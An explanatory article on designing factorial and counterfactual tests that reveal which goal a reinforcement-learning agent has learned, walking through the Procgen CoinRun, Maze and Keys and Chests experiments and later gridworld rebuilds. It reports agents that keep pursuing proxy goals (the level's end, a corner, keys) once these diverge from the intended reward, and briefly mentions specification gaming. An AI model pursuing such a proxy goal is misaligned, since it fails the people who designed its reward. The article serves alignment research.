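# Factorial and counterfactual manipulation of features in reinforcement-learning test environments

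## Why confounded features must be separated to see what an agent pursues

Researchers use factorial and counterfactual manipulation of test environments to find out which feature a reinforcement-learning agent pursues. They need these methods because features tend to occur together in training. If the object that earns the reward is always yellow and always in the same spot, an agent that has learned to seek yellow things, or that spot, scores exactly as well as one that has learned to seek the object. A factorial test recombines the features, so that yellow things appear in other spots and other objects are yellow. A counterfactual test changes one thing in a given environment.

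### A mouse learns mazes

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a score. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes a loop in which, at every step, the learner observes its environment, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rewards from one attempt, or episode, add up to the return. Training increases the return by changing the learner's policy, the rule that turns an observation into an action (or, usually, into a probability for each possible action). In modern work the policy is a neural network, and an agent is such a network after training.

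A good running example is the small environment built for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). A mouse moves up, down, left or right on a 13 by 13 grid, where walls block some of the squares. Reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; otherwise the episode ends after 128 steps. Each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by 0.1% (the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999), so reaching the cheese sooner gives a slightly higher return. If the shortest path to the cheese takes $d$ steps, the best possible return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, or about 0.98 for a path of 20 steps. The network receives three binary grids that mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so the cheese is always visible to it.

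A generator makes each maze, or level, by putting a wall on each square with probability 25% and finding a place for the mouse. This is called procedural generation. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, used it to build Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games whose generators randomise the layout, the artwork and the places where things appear. They did this because agents overfitted small sets of levels, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

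"Seed" refers to two different numbers in this work. The level seed is the number from which the generator builds a level. In Procgen it determines the level completely, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, so the same level seed always gives the same maze. The training seed fixes the random choices of one training run, such as the network's initial weights, so changing it produces a different network even if the levels stay the same.

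### Why more mazes do not help

If the cheese is in the top-left corner of every training level, at least two candidate goals explain everything a successful mouse does: "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner". The first gives a reward of 1 for stepping onto the cheese, and the second gives a reward of 1 for stepping into the corner for the first time. In these levels, the same step earns both rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used the top-right corner of a Procgen maze, and the agent kept going there after the cheese was moved.

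If the cheese is always in the corner during training, rewarding the mouse for reaching the cheese produces the same network as rewarding it for reaching the corner, given the same level seeds and training seed. Every observation, action and reward is identical in the two runs, so every weight update is too. The difference between the two goals therefore has no effect on what the network learns to pursue. Training on more levels makes the mouse better at solving mazes, but it doesn't change this as long as the cheese stays in the corner.

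Features that vary together in this way are confounded, so we cannot tell from behaviour in training which of them the agent uses. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour. If the behaviour is optimal under two different rewards, more observations in the same setting won't distinguish them. The agent has to be observed in a setting where the two rewards favour different behaviour.

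To explain where the mouse goes when the cheese moves, Langosco and colleagues point to inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to pick up some patterns more readily than others. They expect agents to learn a proxy goal (a candidate goal, other than the intended one, that earns high reward in training) when it rests on simpler features or brings reward more often. "Head up and left" seems to rest on simpler features, since a mouse can follow it without using the cheese grid. The training seed could also affect which goal an agent learns, so a single agent is weak evidence about a training method, although the behaviour that Langosco and colleagues describe held across several training seeds.

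A test separates only the candidate goals that its designer thought of, and more than these two could fit the training levels. "Go as far up and left as the walls allow" may fit about as well, and "go to the corner if there is cheese in it" fits perfectly.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese to the middle of the maze and the mouse fails to get it. The mouse may have run straight to the empty corner, or it may have bumped around near its starting square until time ran out. Both failures give a return of zero, but they have very different explanations.

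The first case is goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues define as an agent earning low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a different reward. The second is a failure of capability. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. The mouse's reward is correct, because the mouse is rewarded for getting cheese, which is what the designer wanted.

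The distinction affects what to do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. Improving the world model should prevent some of the agent's mistakes, but if the reward model is skewed, the same improvement makes the agent reach the wrong outcome more reliably.

How would one tell the two apart on paper? Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent took. One averages over possible goals $R$, weighted by how plausible each is beforehand:

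$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages in the same way over arbitrary policies, which they call devices, without assuming a goal. If test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average, the policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal. They tried this on a small grid where any open square could be the goal. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that navigated to the old goal square after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random off it.

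This result comes from a small grid, and the method does not scale. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the sums soon become intractable and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down. The other half of their definition is also imprecise. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that they never formally define how low "low reward" has to be.

Two simple measurements largely distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from a loss of skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first checked that their agents still collected the cheese in levels where it was in the corner. Then they took levels with the cheese elsewhere and scored the same agents on the proxy goal, giving a point for reaching the corner, though no agent had trained on that score. If an agent does well on both measurements but misses the moved cheese, it has kept its skill and is using it to reach the corner.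 An agent that does badly on both has become worse at mazes, so its failure to reach the cheese is not evidence about its goal.

### Which levels can separate two goals

Moving the cheese seems the obvious thing to do, but it does not always work, and a definition helps to see why. Write $R$ for the intended goal, $\tilde R$ for the proxy goal, $\theta$ for a level, and $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in that level under goal $R$. For each goal, gather up all the policies that do as well as possible in the level. There are usually many, because a maze can have several shortest paths and because it is irrelevant what a policy would do on squares it never visits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if

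$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

On such a level, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended goal, so training never favors another policy over one that pursues the proxy perfectly.

A level is distinguishing, for some chosen margin $C \ge 0$, if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\not\subseteq\;\bigl\{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ge \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\bigr\}.$$

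In these levels, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal. With $C=0$, every level belongs to one of the two types. With a larger $C$, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy there can reduce the return on the intended goal, but by no more than $C$.

In the mouse example, a level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing whether or not the mouse can reach it. If the mouse can reach the corner, a shortest path there is also a shortest path to the cheese. If walls block the corner, every policy gets zero reward under both goals, so all policies tie for best.

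If the cheese is 20 steps away and not in the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there is perfect for the proxy but earns nothing on the intended goal, where the best return is about 0.98. The level is therefore distinguishing for any margin below that. It remains distinguishing if the mouse cannot reach the corner, because every policy is then equally good for the proxy, including those that never touch the cheese. But if walls cut off the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing even though the cheese is not in the corner, because no policy can earn anything on the intended goal and all are equally good at it. In about 7% of the levels in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at random, the mouse could not reach it.

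The definition requires only that some proxy-perfect policy does badly, which is why the paper's full term is "possibly" distinguishing. A mouse that visits the corner first and then goes to the cheese is also perfect for the proxy, and it loses only the small discount for reaching the cheese late. An experimenter would pass this mouse if they counted pieces of cheese, but not if they recorded which place it reached first.

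Including a few levels that distinguish the features in training may not solve the problem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always goes to the corner earns the maximum return on the other levels and at least zero on the distinguishing ones, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the optimum. In practice, training only gets within some $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may therefore produce the corner-seeking policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is possible and also observed it in experiments. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mouse kept misgeneralizing until about one level in ten had its cheese placed at random. Features can therefore be confounded in practice even when their correlation in the training data is well short of perfect.

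### Recombining features or changing one

The first remedy is to cross the features, which experimenters call a factorial design. Suppose the mouse could see colours and the training cheese was always yellow and always in the corner. A crossed test uses yellow cheese in the corner, yellow cheese elsewhere, white cheese in the corner and white cheese elsewhere. Comparing the four can show whether colour matters, whether place matters, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. For instance, the mouse might follow yellow cheese anywhere but take white cheese only in the corner, which a test that moved only yellow cheese could not reveal.

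*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) applies the idea on a larger scale in maze experiments. Many of the agents trained with a single goal object, such as a red cross, so colour and shape were confounded. The tests combined four colours with six shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent ran for 100 episodes on each pair, and the experimenters recorded which object it reached first, if either. Training does not constrain what an agent does when it meets a new pair, but the agents' preferences were mostly stable, at least in these mazes. A model that gave each object a single score predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that were not used to fit it.

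The second remedy is to change one variable and keep the rest of the level the same, which is what "counterfactual" means here. For example, the cheese in a maze can be moved while the walls and starting square stay fixed. A simulator can run this altered case directly, whereas with people or history one can only guess what would have happened. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 copies of one maze, with identical walls and mouse position but the cheese on a different square in each. The resulting map of returns showed blind spots, squares where an agent missed the cheese although it found it on others.

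Drawing new levels at random would not have given the same information, because levels with the cheese in different places also differ in their walls and the mouse's starting position. Changing the level seed cannot make the edit either, since a new seed redraws everything at once. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls seed-only generators black boxes for this reason and contrasts them with controllable environments, in which the researcher sets colours or object counts directly. Of the 55 environments it lists, 21 rely at least partly on black-box seeds, and there both remedies require modifying the generator itself.

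Even an edit aimed at one feature changes others. Moving the cheese, for example, changes the length of the walk and may put the cheese in a corridor that leads to the corner, where a mouse with no interest in cheese would still run into it.

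## How the Procgen goal misgeneralization tests were built

Langosco and colleagues built their tests from three Procgen games: CoinRun, a platform game; Maze, which they modified in two ways; and Heist, which they turned into a game of keys and chests. In each game, they trained agents on levels where certain features went together, then tested them on levels where those features no longer did. Except in one series of CoinRun experiments, training never included the test environment.

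### How the agents were trained

All the agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. PPO trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the reward still to come, then compares results with the critic's estimates. In these agents, the actor and critic shared their image-processing layers. After training, only the actor affects what the agent does, but an experimenter can still read the critic's estimates.

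Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one GPU. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents could need as many as 10,000 levels to learn to handle new ones. These agents had ten times that many, so if one fails a test, an unfamiliar layout is probably not the reason.

The agents also had no memory, because the network had no recurrent layers and received one frame at a time. An agent that ran past a coin and found nothing at the end of the level could not remember the coin once it was off the screen.

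Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with ten training seeds in each experiment.

### CoinRun: moving the coin

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. The ordinary level generator always puts the coin at the right end, next to a wall, so at least four goals fit the training levels: get the coin, get to the wall, get to the end of the level, and keep moving right.

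For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place the agent could reach. They kept the starting side, the kinds of enemies and obstacles, the end wall and the reward the same. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, dodging enemies on the way.

The researchers counted two kinds of failure. On levels like those used in training, they counted capability failures, which were episodes in which the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end. On levels with a randomly placed coin, they counted goal misgeneralization, which was an episode in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end. Reaching the end is already some evidence of skill, since an agent that can no longer jump doesn't get there.

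Counting missed coins is a flawed measure because an agent can get a coin without trying. The agent has to cross the whole level to reach the right end, and a randomly placed coin will sometimes be in its way. Touching the coin ends the episode, so accidental and deliberate pickups look the same in the results.

Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent ran into a coin it could not see, which gives a baseline for an agent that ignores the coin. Suppose, for example, that an agent hits the invisible coin in 30 levels out of 100 and reaches the end without it in the other 70. If coins have no effect on its behaviour, it should also miss about 70 out of 100 visible coins. The highest misgeneralization rate one could expect would then be about 70%, even for an agent that ignores coins.

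Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the right end missed it less often than the baseline predicts. So "the agent ignores the coin" describes most episodes well but isn't quite true. Most likely, a visible coin slightly attracts the agent. But an episode counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin *and* reaches the end, so the count would also fall if seeing a coin in an unfamiliar place made the agent die or get stuck more often. Separate counts of coins collected and deaths on the test levels would distinguish these explanations.

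### How much variation in training is enough?

Langosco and colleagues then varied the training levels and kept the test the same. They trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different percentage of levels, from 0% to 20%. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further.

Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000. An agent that always ran to the end would lose an average of at most 0.2 of the 10 points per episode. Even this small loss of reward changed what the agents did in most test levels.

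Two percent is not always enough. The mouse of Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10%, and Langosco and colleagues found a case in Maze, described below, that was much harder to correct. The kind of variation could matter too. In a similar experiment by Shah and colleagues, recorded in *coinrun videos*, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand 20% of the level learned to get the coin wherever it was in the level. The agent trained with the coin only at the very end ran there and stayed until the episode timed out.

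### Maze: moving the cheese

In Maze, by contrast, the ordinary generator puts the cheese at a random spot, so Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game to confound the cheese with its location. They trained agents on a version where the cheese was always in the upper right corner and tested them on the original game. As the previous section described, the agents kept going to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues also weakened the link between the cheese and the corner gradually. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze and enlarged the region from one run to the next, from size 1 (the corner itself) to size 16. Reward in fully random mazes rose as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, when the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position well. Langosco and colleagues call this somewhat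 surprising, and it contrasts with the 2% result in CoinRun. One difference is that a few of the CoinRun levels had coins far from the usual place, while the cheese in Maze only spread outward from the corner. When the region is small, a mouse that heads for the corner always gets close to the cheese and may only need to learn the last few steps. Nobody has shown that this explains the contrast, and the games differ in other ways.

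The Maze scores are average rewards without an invisible-cheese baseline, though one is just as necessary here. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every square walled off and opens walls one at a time, only between squares that are not yet connected. The finished maze has no loops and exactly one route between any two squares, so a mouse heading for the corner cannot go around cheese that lies on the way.

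### Maze: yellow gem or red line

CoinRun and the first Maze experiment confounded an object with its location. The second Maze experiment confounded two visual features of the same object. Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and placed it at a random spot in each training maze.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reran the experiment using the original code and describe the levels more fully in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. Their layout, size, background texture and the position of the line varied at random. Reaching the line earned 10 points and ended the episode, which otherwise ended after 500 steps. The goal was always a yellow line, so an agent could find it equally well by looking for something yellow or for something line-shaped.

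The test mazes replaced the yellow line from training with a yellow gem and a red line, both placed at random, so each object shared one feature with the training goal. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner. Otherwise, it chose the gem 91 times out of 102 (89%) and the line 11 times.

Langosco and colleagues excluded mazes in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This is sensible, because touching the line in those mazes doesn't show which object the agent prefers. In some other mazes, the gem lies on the only route to the line, so an agent pursuing the line would touch the gem first. These mazes should be excluded too, but the paper doesn't mention excluding them.

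How much could this matter? Let $q$ be the share of mazes in which the line blocks the way to the gem. Both objects have random positions, so the gem blocks the way to the line in a share $q$ as well. Excluding only the first group leaves $1-q$ of the mazes. If touching the gem counts as choosing it, an agent that always heads for the line would be recorded as choosing the gem in a share

$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

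of the mazes that remain. With $q$ at one fifth, that is 25%. The one-sided exclusion could therefore inflate the preference for the gem, but it could not turn a consistent line-seeker into an agent that picks the gem 89% of the time.

A preference for the gem over the line shows that colour outweighed shape when the two conflicted, but not whether shape mattered at all. An agent that ignores shape would choose the gem, and so would an agent that uses both features but gives colour more weight. Telling these apart would require offering, for example, a yellow gem and a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that the objects also differed in visibility, with lines much harder to see than gems at the resolution the agents received. They also found that retraining with a different training seed could change an agent's preference.

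### Keys and Chests: reversing a ratio

The last game tests whether the agent pursues a means as if it were an end. It is adapted from the Procgen game Heist, in which a gem is hidden behind a network of coloured locks. According to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the documentation of the Procgen package, the keys are scattered around a maze, and a display shows which ones the player has collected. Langosco and colleagues kept the maze, the keys and the display, and put chests in the maze. A key opens any chest and is then used up. The agent gets a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up a key.

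With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(k,c)$ chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys ($c = 2k$), so an agent could open at most $k$ chests. Every key could open a chest, and finding keys was the bottleneck. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests ($k = 2c$), so an agent could open at most $c$ chests and half of the keys were useless.

The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Some apparently mistook the keys in the inventory display, in the top right corner of the screen, for keys in the maze, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because keys come up more often than rewards.

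This is the least clear-cut of the four results. "Collect keys" is not a perfect proxy in training, since an agent that only collected keys would earn no reward, so the agents must also have learned something about chests. Collecting surplus keys is also a minor mistake, because it takes time but doesn't reduce the number of chests the agent can open. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour before the last chest reduces that chest's value by about 5%. Fixating on the inventory is a much more serious mistake, because the agent never opens the chest, but they report that this happened only occasionally.

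The agents' average return was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels, but what this means depends on the highest possible return in each. Going from 5 keys and 10 chests to 10 keys and 5 chests leaves the maximum at 5 chests, but going to 6 keys and 3 chests lowers it to 3, so even a perfect agent would earn less. A better measure would be the share of available chests that the agent opened, together with the number of keys it picked up after it already had enough. The key count would also need a baseline, because an agent will run over some keys by accident on its way to a chest.

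### The coin, the wall or the direction

Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agent was mostly not pursuing the coin, but it did not show what the agent was pursuing instead. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent heading for a tall, left-facing wall would behave just like one that moves right, since every level ends in such a wall. They made two further manipulations to narrow down the possibilities, one using the critic and the other using the actor.

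To study the critic, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from CoinRun levels and averaged the critic's estimates. The images fall into eight groups: the agent at the beginning of the level, in the middle, at the end, or past the end, each with and without a visible coin. This is a small factorial design with two factors, the agent's position and the coin's visibility. It includes combinations that never occurred in training, such as the end of the level without a coin.

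The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin made no discernible difference at any of these positions. If the critic had learned that coins bring reward, its estimate should have been higher for images with a coin.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. But the maps sometimes also highlighted the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws, and the researchers acknowledge that the maps alone cannot rule out some role for the coin. The comparison of averages is easier to interpret because it measures how much the estimate changes when a coin is present.

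The critic seems to have learned that the end wall is valuable. Since the actor learned with the critic's help, one might expect it to be heading for the wall too. Ordinary levels can't confirm this, because an agent whose goal is to reach the wall and an agent whose goal is to move right would both run right and stop at the wall. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish them, because the wall stays in the same place and still blocks the way.

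So Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. With nothing to stop the agent, the two goals lead to different behaviour:

- If the agent is trying to reach the wall, it should stop there, or turn back after passing through.
- If it is trying to move right, it should keep going.

The agent kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. If the cases are independent, this implies with 95% confidence that it would stop there less than about 3% of the time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training, but the agent kept running. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. This is possible because the actor doesn't use the critic's estimate when it chooses an action.

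The result also bears on the invisible-coin baseline, where the actor seemed to respond slightly to the coin but the critic's estimates showed no discernible response. These findings are compatible if the actor and critic use different features, but they show that one can't infer an agent's goal from its critic.

The agent's behavior in the wall test fits more than one goal. An agent trying to get as far as possible from its starting point would also run through the wall. Because the agent always starts on the left, none of these tests separates that goal from "move right". Mirrored levels, with the start on the right, would separate the two, but an agent that has never had to run left might simply be bad at it.

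### Which tests change one variable

The modified games are public, in a code repository called procgenAISC. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), an account of a course project that built on this repository, gives the command for starting the modified CoinRun, a separate game named coinrun_aisc. The user can choose the level seed and so replay a particular test level. Whether a given seed produces the same platforms in coinrun_aisc as in ordinary CoinRun, with only the coin moved, depends on the order in which the code draws its random numbers.

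The published results compare averages over many levels, so they don't rely on matched pairs. Averaging largely cancels out accidental differences between layouts, but not changes that come with the edit every time. Most of the tests include such changes.

| Test | Intended change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | Position of the coin | The end of the level is empty, and reaching it no longer ends the episode |
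| CoinRun, visible or invisible coin | Whether the agent can see the coin | Nothing in the layout |
| Maze, cheese moved | Position of the cheese | The corner is empty, and the route to the cheese has a different length |
| Maze, gem against line | Colour of one object, shape of the other | There are two objects instead of one, and they are not equally visible |
| Keys and Chests | Ratio of keys to chests | At least one of the two counts, the share of useful keys, and how full the inventory gets |
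| CoinRun, critic's estimates | Stage of the level, presence of a coin | The scenery differs from stage to stage |
| CoinRun, permeable wall | Whether the wall blocks the agent | There is space to enter beyond the wall |

The permeable wall is the behavioral test that comes closest to changing only one variable. It changes a rule of the game, and if the picture stays the same until the agent touches the wall, only that change can explain why the agent keeps going. If the agent can see open space behind the wall as it approaches, the test also changes what the agent sees, and that space might attract it.

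Moving the coin combines two edits, removing a coin from one place and adding a coin in another. Varying these edits independently gives four kinds of level. Training used levels with a coin only at the end, and the main test used levels with a coin only somewhere else. The invisible-coin baseline adds a third kind, because the agent sees no coin in those levels. Comparing the main test with this baseline is cleaner than comparing it with training, because the end of the level is empty in both the test and the baseline, and they differ only in whether the agent can see the coin.

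Langosco and colleagues report no test of the remaining kind of level, which has one coin at the end and another along the way. Such a test would help assess an explanation they raise, that the agent may not recognize a coin away from its usual position. An agent that runs past the first coin and reaches the second can't be reacting to the lack of a coin at the end. It could still be running to the right, or it could be seeking coins but recognizing them only when they are next to a wall. Removing the wall behind the last coin would be the next edit to try.

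Keys and Chests is harder to repair, because the ratio of keys to chests cannot change unless at least one of the counts does. Adding keys while keeping the number of chests the same also adds objects to the maze, and changing the ratio while keeping the total the same changes both counts. The solution is to vary the number of keys and the number of chests separately, over several values each, and see whether the agent's behaviour follows the ratio, the number of keys, or the total number of objects.

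## Choosing between small gridworlds and rich generated worlds

Varying the numbers of keys and chests separately requires many kinds of test level, and many agents too if the training levels vary. Langosco and colleagues used about 30 GPU hours to train each Procgen agent, so an experimenter has to choose a world before settling the rest of the design. In a small gridworld, agents take little compute to train and exact calculations are possible. A rich generated world is harder for an agent, so what it learns there is more likely to count as a goal.

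### What an agent costs

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with the original Procgen maze and its yellow line, where training each agent took about 40 GPU hours. They then fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and made some other repairs, after which each agent took about 40 GPU minutes. Most of the reduction came from training for 10 million steps, compared with 200 million for Langosco and colleagues. They went on to train over 1,000 agents. Every 1,000 agents took about 670 GPU hours, compared with 40,000 in the original setup.

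Abdel Sadek and colleagues shortened training without reducing the number of steps. They wrote their gridworlds in JAX, a library that compiles Python code for graphics chips, so the simulator runs on the same chip as the network and runs 256 levels at once. Training for 200 million steps took about 40 minutes, though some of the speedup comes from a newer chip and smaller observations.

JAX has sped up rich worlds too. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a survival game with nine generated floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements. An agent can train in it for a billion steps in about an hour.

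| World | Steps per agent | Time per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games, Langosco and colleagues | 200 million | about 30 hours (V100) |
| 5 by 5 maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek | 10 million | about 40 minutes |
| Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | 200 million | about 40 minutes (A100) |
| Keys and Chests gridworld, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | 400 million | about 60 minutes (A100) |
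| Craftax, Matthews and colleagues | 1 billion | about an hour (RTX 4090) |

The Craftax time is for agents that receive a list of numbers describing their surroundings, and the version with images runs about ten times slower. Even so, saving compute is a weaker reason to choose small worlds than it was in 2023. The better reason is that one can work out what a perfect agent would do in them.

### Three Procgen games rebuilt as gridworlds

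Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt three of the Procgen tests as gridworlds because their own simulator made it easier to generate the levels they wanted and to analyse them. Each gridworld has 13 by 13 squares and two level generators, one for distinguishing levels and one for non-distinguishing levels, though the generators separate the two kinds only approximately. The main test takes all its levels from the distinguishing generator. In training, a share $\alpha$ of the levels comes from that generator. They varied $\alpha$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained at 0 and 1.

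- *Cheese in the Corner* is the mouse maze that has served as the running example.
- *Cheese on a Dish* adds a dish. In training the cheese lies on the dish, and in the test they usually lie on different squares. Reaching either one ends the episode, but only the cheese brings a reward.
- *Keys and Chests* has 3 keys and 10 chests in training, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. An agent can open at most three chests in both, so unreachable objects aside, the number of rewards has the same ceiling.

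As in the mouse maze, the agents receive binary grids, or channels, instead of pictures, with separate channels for each kind of object. This lets the experimenter control how conspicuous a feature is. The cheese and the dish would otherwise be symmetrical, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues copied the dish's position into six channels and gave the cheese one. When they gave the dish only one channel, every training method was fairly robust to goal misgeneralization, even with few distinguishing levels. Extra channels made ordinary training much more prone to it. In Procgen, the experimenter would have to redraw the dish to make the same adjustment, and other features of the picture might also affect the result.

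If a gridworld agent prefers dishes to cheese, the encoding that the experimenter chose may be part of the reason.

A small world also makes it possible to compute the best possible score exactly. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the shortest path to the cheese, which determines the highest possible return. Walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of the levels that have it in the corner, but in only about 7% of those that have it at a random spot. A flawless agent would therefore get the cheese more often in the test than in training, so someone comparing raw averages could overlook a loss of skill.

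*Keys and Chests* is harder, because an agent can visit the objects in many orders. With $k$ keys, $c$ chests and $m=\min(k,c)$, the number of orders to check is

$$\frac{k!}{(k-m)!}\cdot\frac{c!}{(c-m)!}\cdot\frac{1}{m+1}\binom{2m}{m}.$$

For 3 keys and 10 chests there are $6\times720\times5=21{,}600$ orders, where the last factor counts the ways to mix keys and chests so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried every order, but this becomes impractical at larger counts, since ten keys and ten chests would give about $2\times10^{17}$. An experiment that crosses the two counts and still needs the best return would need to stop at about five of each (604,800 orders) or use a more efficient algorithm.

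### Telling a goal-directed path from a blind one

Langosco and colleagues also needed a small world for their test of goal-directedness. The test compares the probability of a path if it comes from an agent pursuing some goal ($p_{\text{agt}}$) with its probability if it comes from a "device" that has no goal ($p_{\text{dev}}$).

The experiment used four kinds of scripted path on a 20 by 20 grid and did not train a network. Three kinds are shortest paths from a random start: to the goal in its usual place, to that same place after the goal has moved, and to the goal's new place. The fourth imitates a policy that has memorised a single route. It moves randomly for 50 steps, unless it reaches the route, which it then follows to the end.

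Suppose first that the agent is heading for a particular square. It makes the best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the four moves at random, which gives the best move a total probability of $1-\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is unknown, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. If exactly one move is best at each of $n$ steps, a flawless path has probability

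$$\int_0^1\Bigl(1-\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon\Bigr)^{n}d\varepsilon=\frac{4}{3(n+1)}\Bigl(1-4^{-(n+1)}\Bigr).$$

For 20 steps this is about 0.063. The goal could be any of up to 400 squares, so this goal contributes about 0.00016 to the average over goals, or 8.7 as a negative logarithm. Random moves would produce the same path about once in a trillion tries.

A device's only input is the kind of square it is facing: empty, wall, start or goal. With four possible moves for each kind of square, there are $4^4=256$ fixed rules, such as "right if the square is empty, up if it is a wall". The calculation averages over devices and over $\varepsilon$ in the same way.

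| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorised route, new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller logarithm means a more probable path. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the last column is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$. For the path to the old place, the gap of 15.9 gives odds of about 8 million to one in favour of a goal. For the memorised route, the device explanation has the smaller logarithm by about 3, so the probability of a goal is roughly 0.05. The table gives 0.0674 because its logarithms are rounded. The value of 69 is about what chance would give, since $50\ln4\approx69.3$.

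Both paths with a moved goal get the same verdict, although one policy fails at its task and the other succeeds. Telling them apart requires checking either the reward or which square contributes most to the sum over goals.

The calculation isn't feasible in a game like CoinRun. Even with an agreed list of goals, it would require the best move for each goal in every situation. A shortest-path algorithm can find those moves in a grid, but in Procgen the nearest substitute is to train a separate agent on each goal. At 30 GPU hours per agent, 400 goals would take 12,000 GPU hours with only one training seed per goal.

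A device in the grid is a table with four rows, but a device that sees images of 64 by 64 pixels in three colour channels needs a row for every possible image. Experimenters could restrict devices to a few hand-picked features, but whether an agent counts as goal-directed would then depend on which features they picked. If a device may see obstacles, "run right and jump when something is in the way" is a device, and the CoinRun agents might no longer count as goal-directed. In large worlds, experimenters therefore check skill and score the proxy separately instead.

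### What a toy agent may never learn

The best argument for rich worlds starts from the requirement that a misgeneralizing agent stay capable. Langosco and colleagues argue that agents need diverse training to do so, because without it they tend to memorise sequences of moves. In the 5 by 5 maze, a trained agent reaches an object in four steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent. An agent could follow such a short route without having anything as general as a goal.

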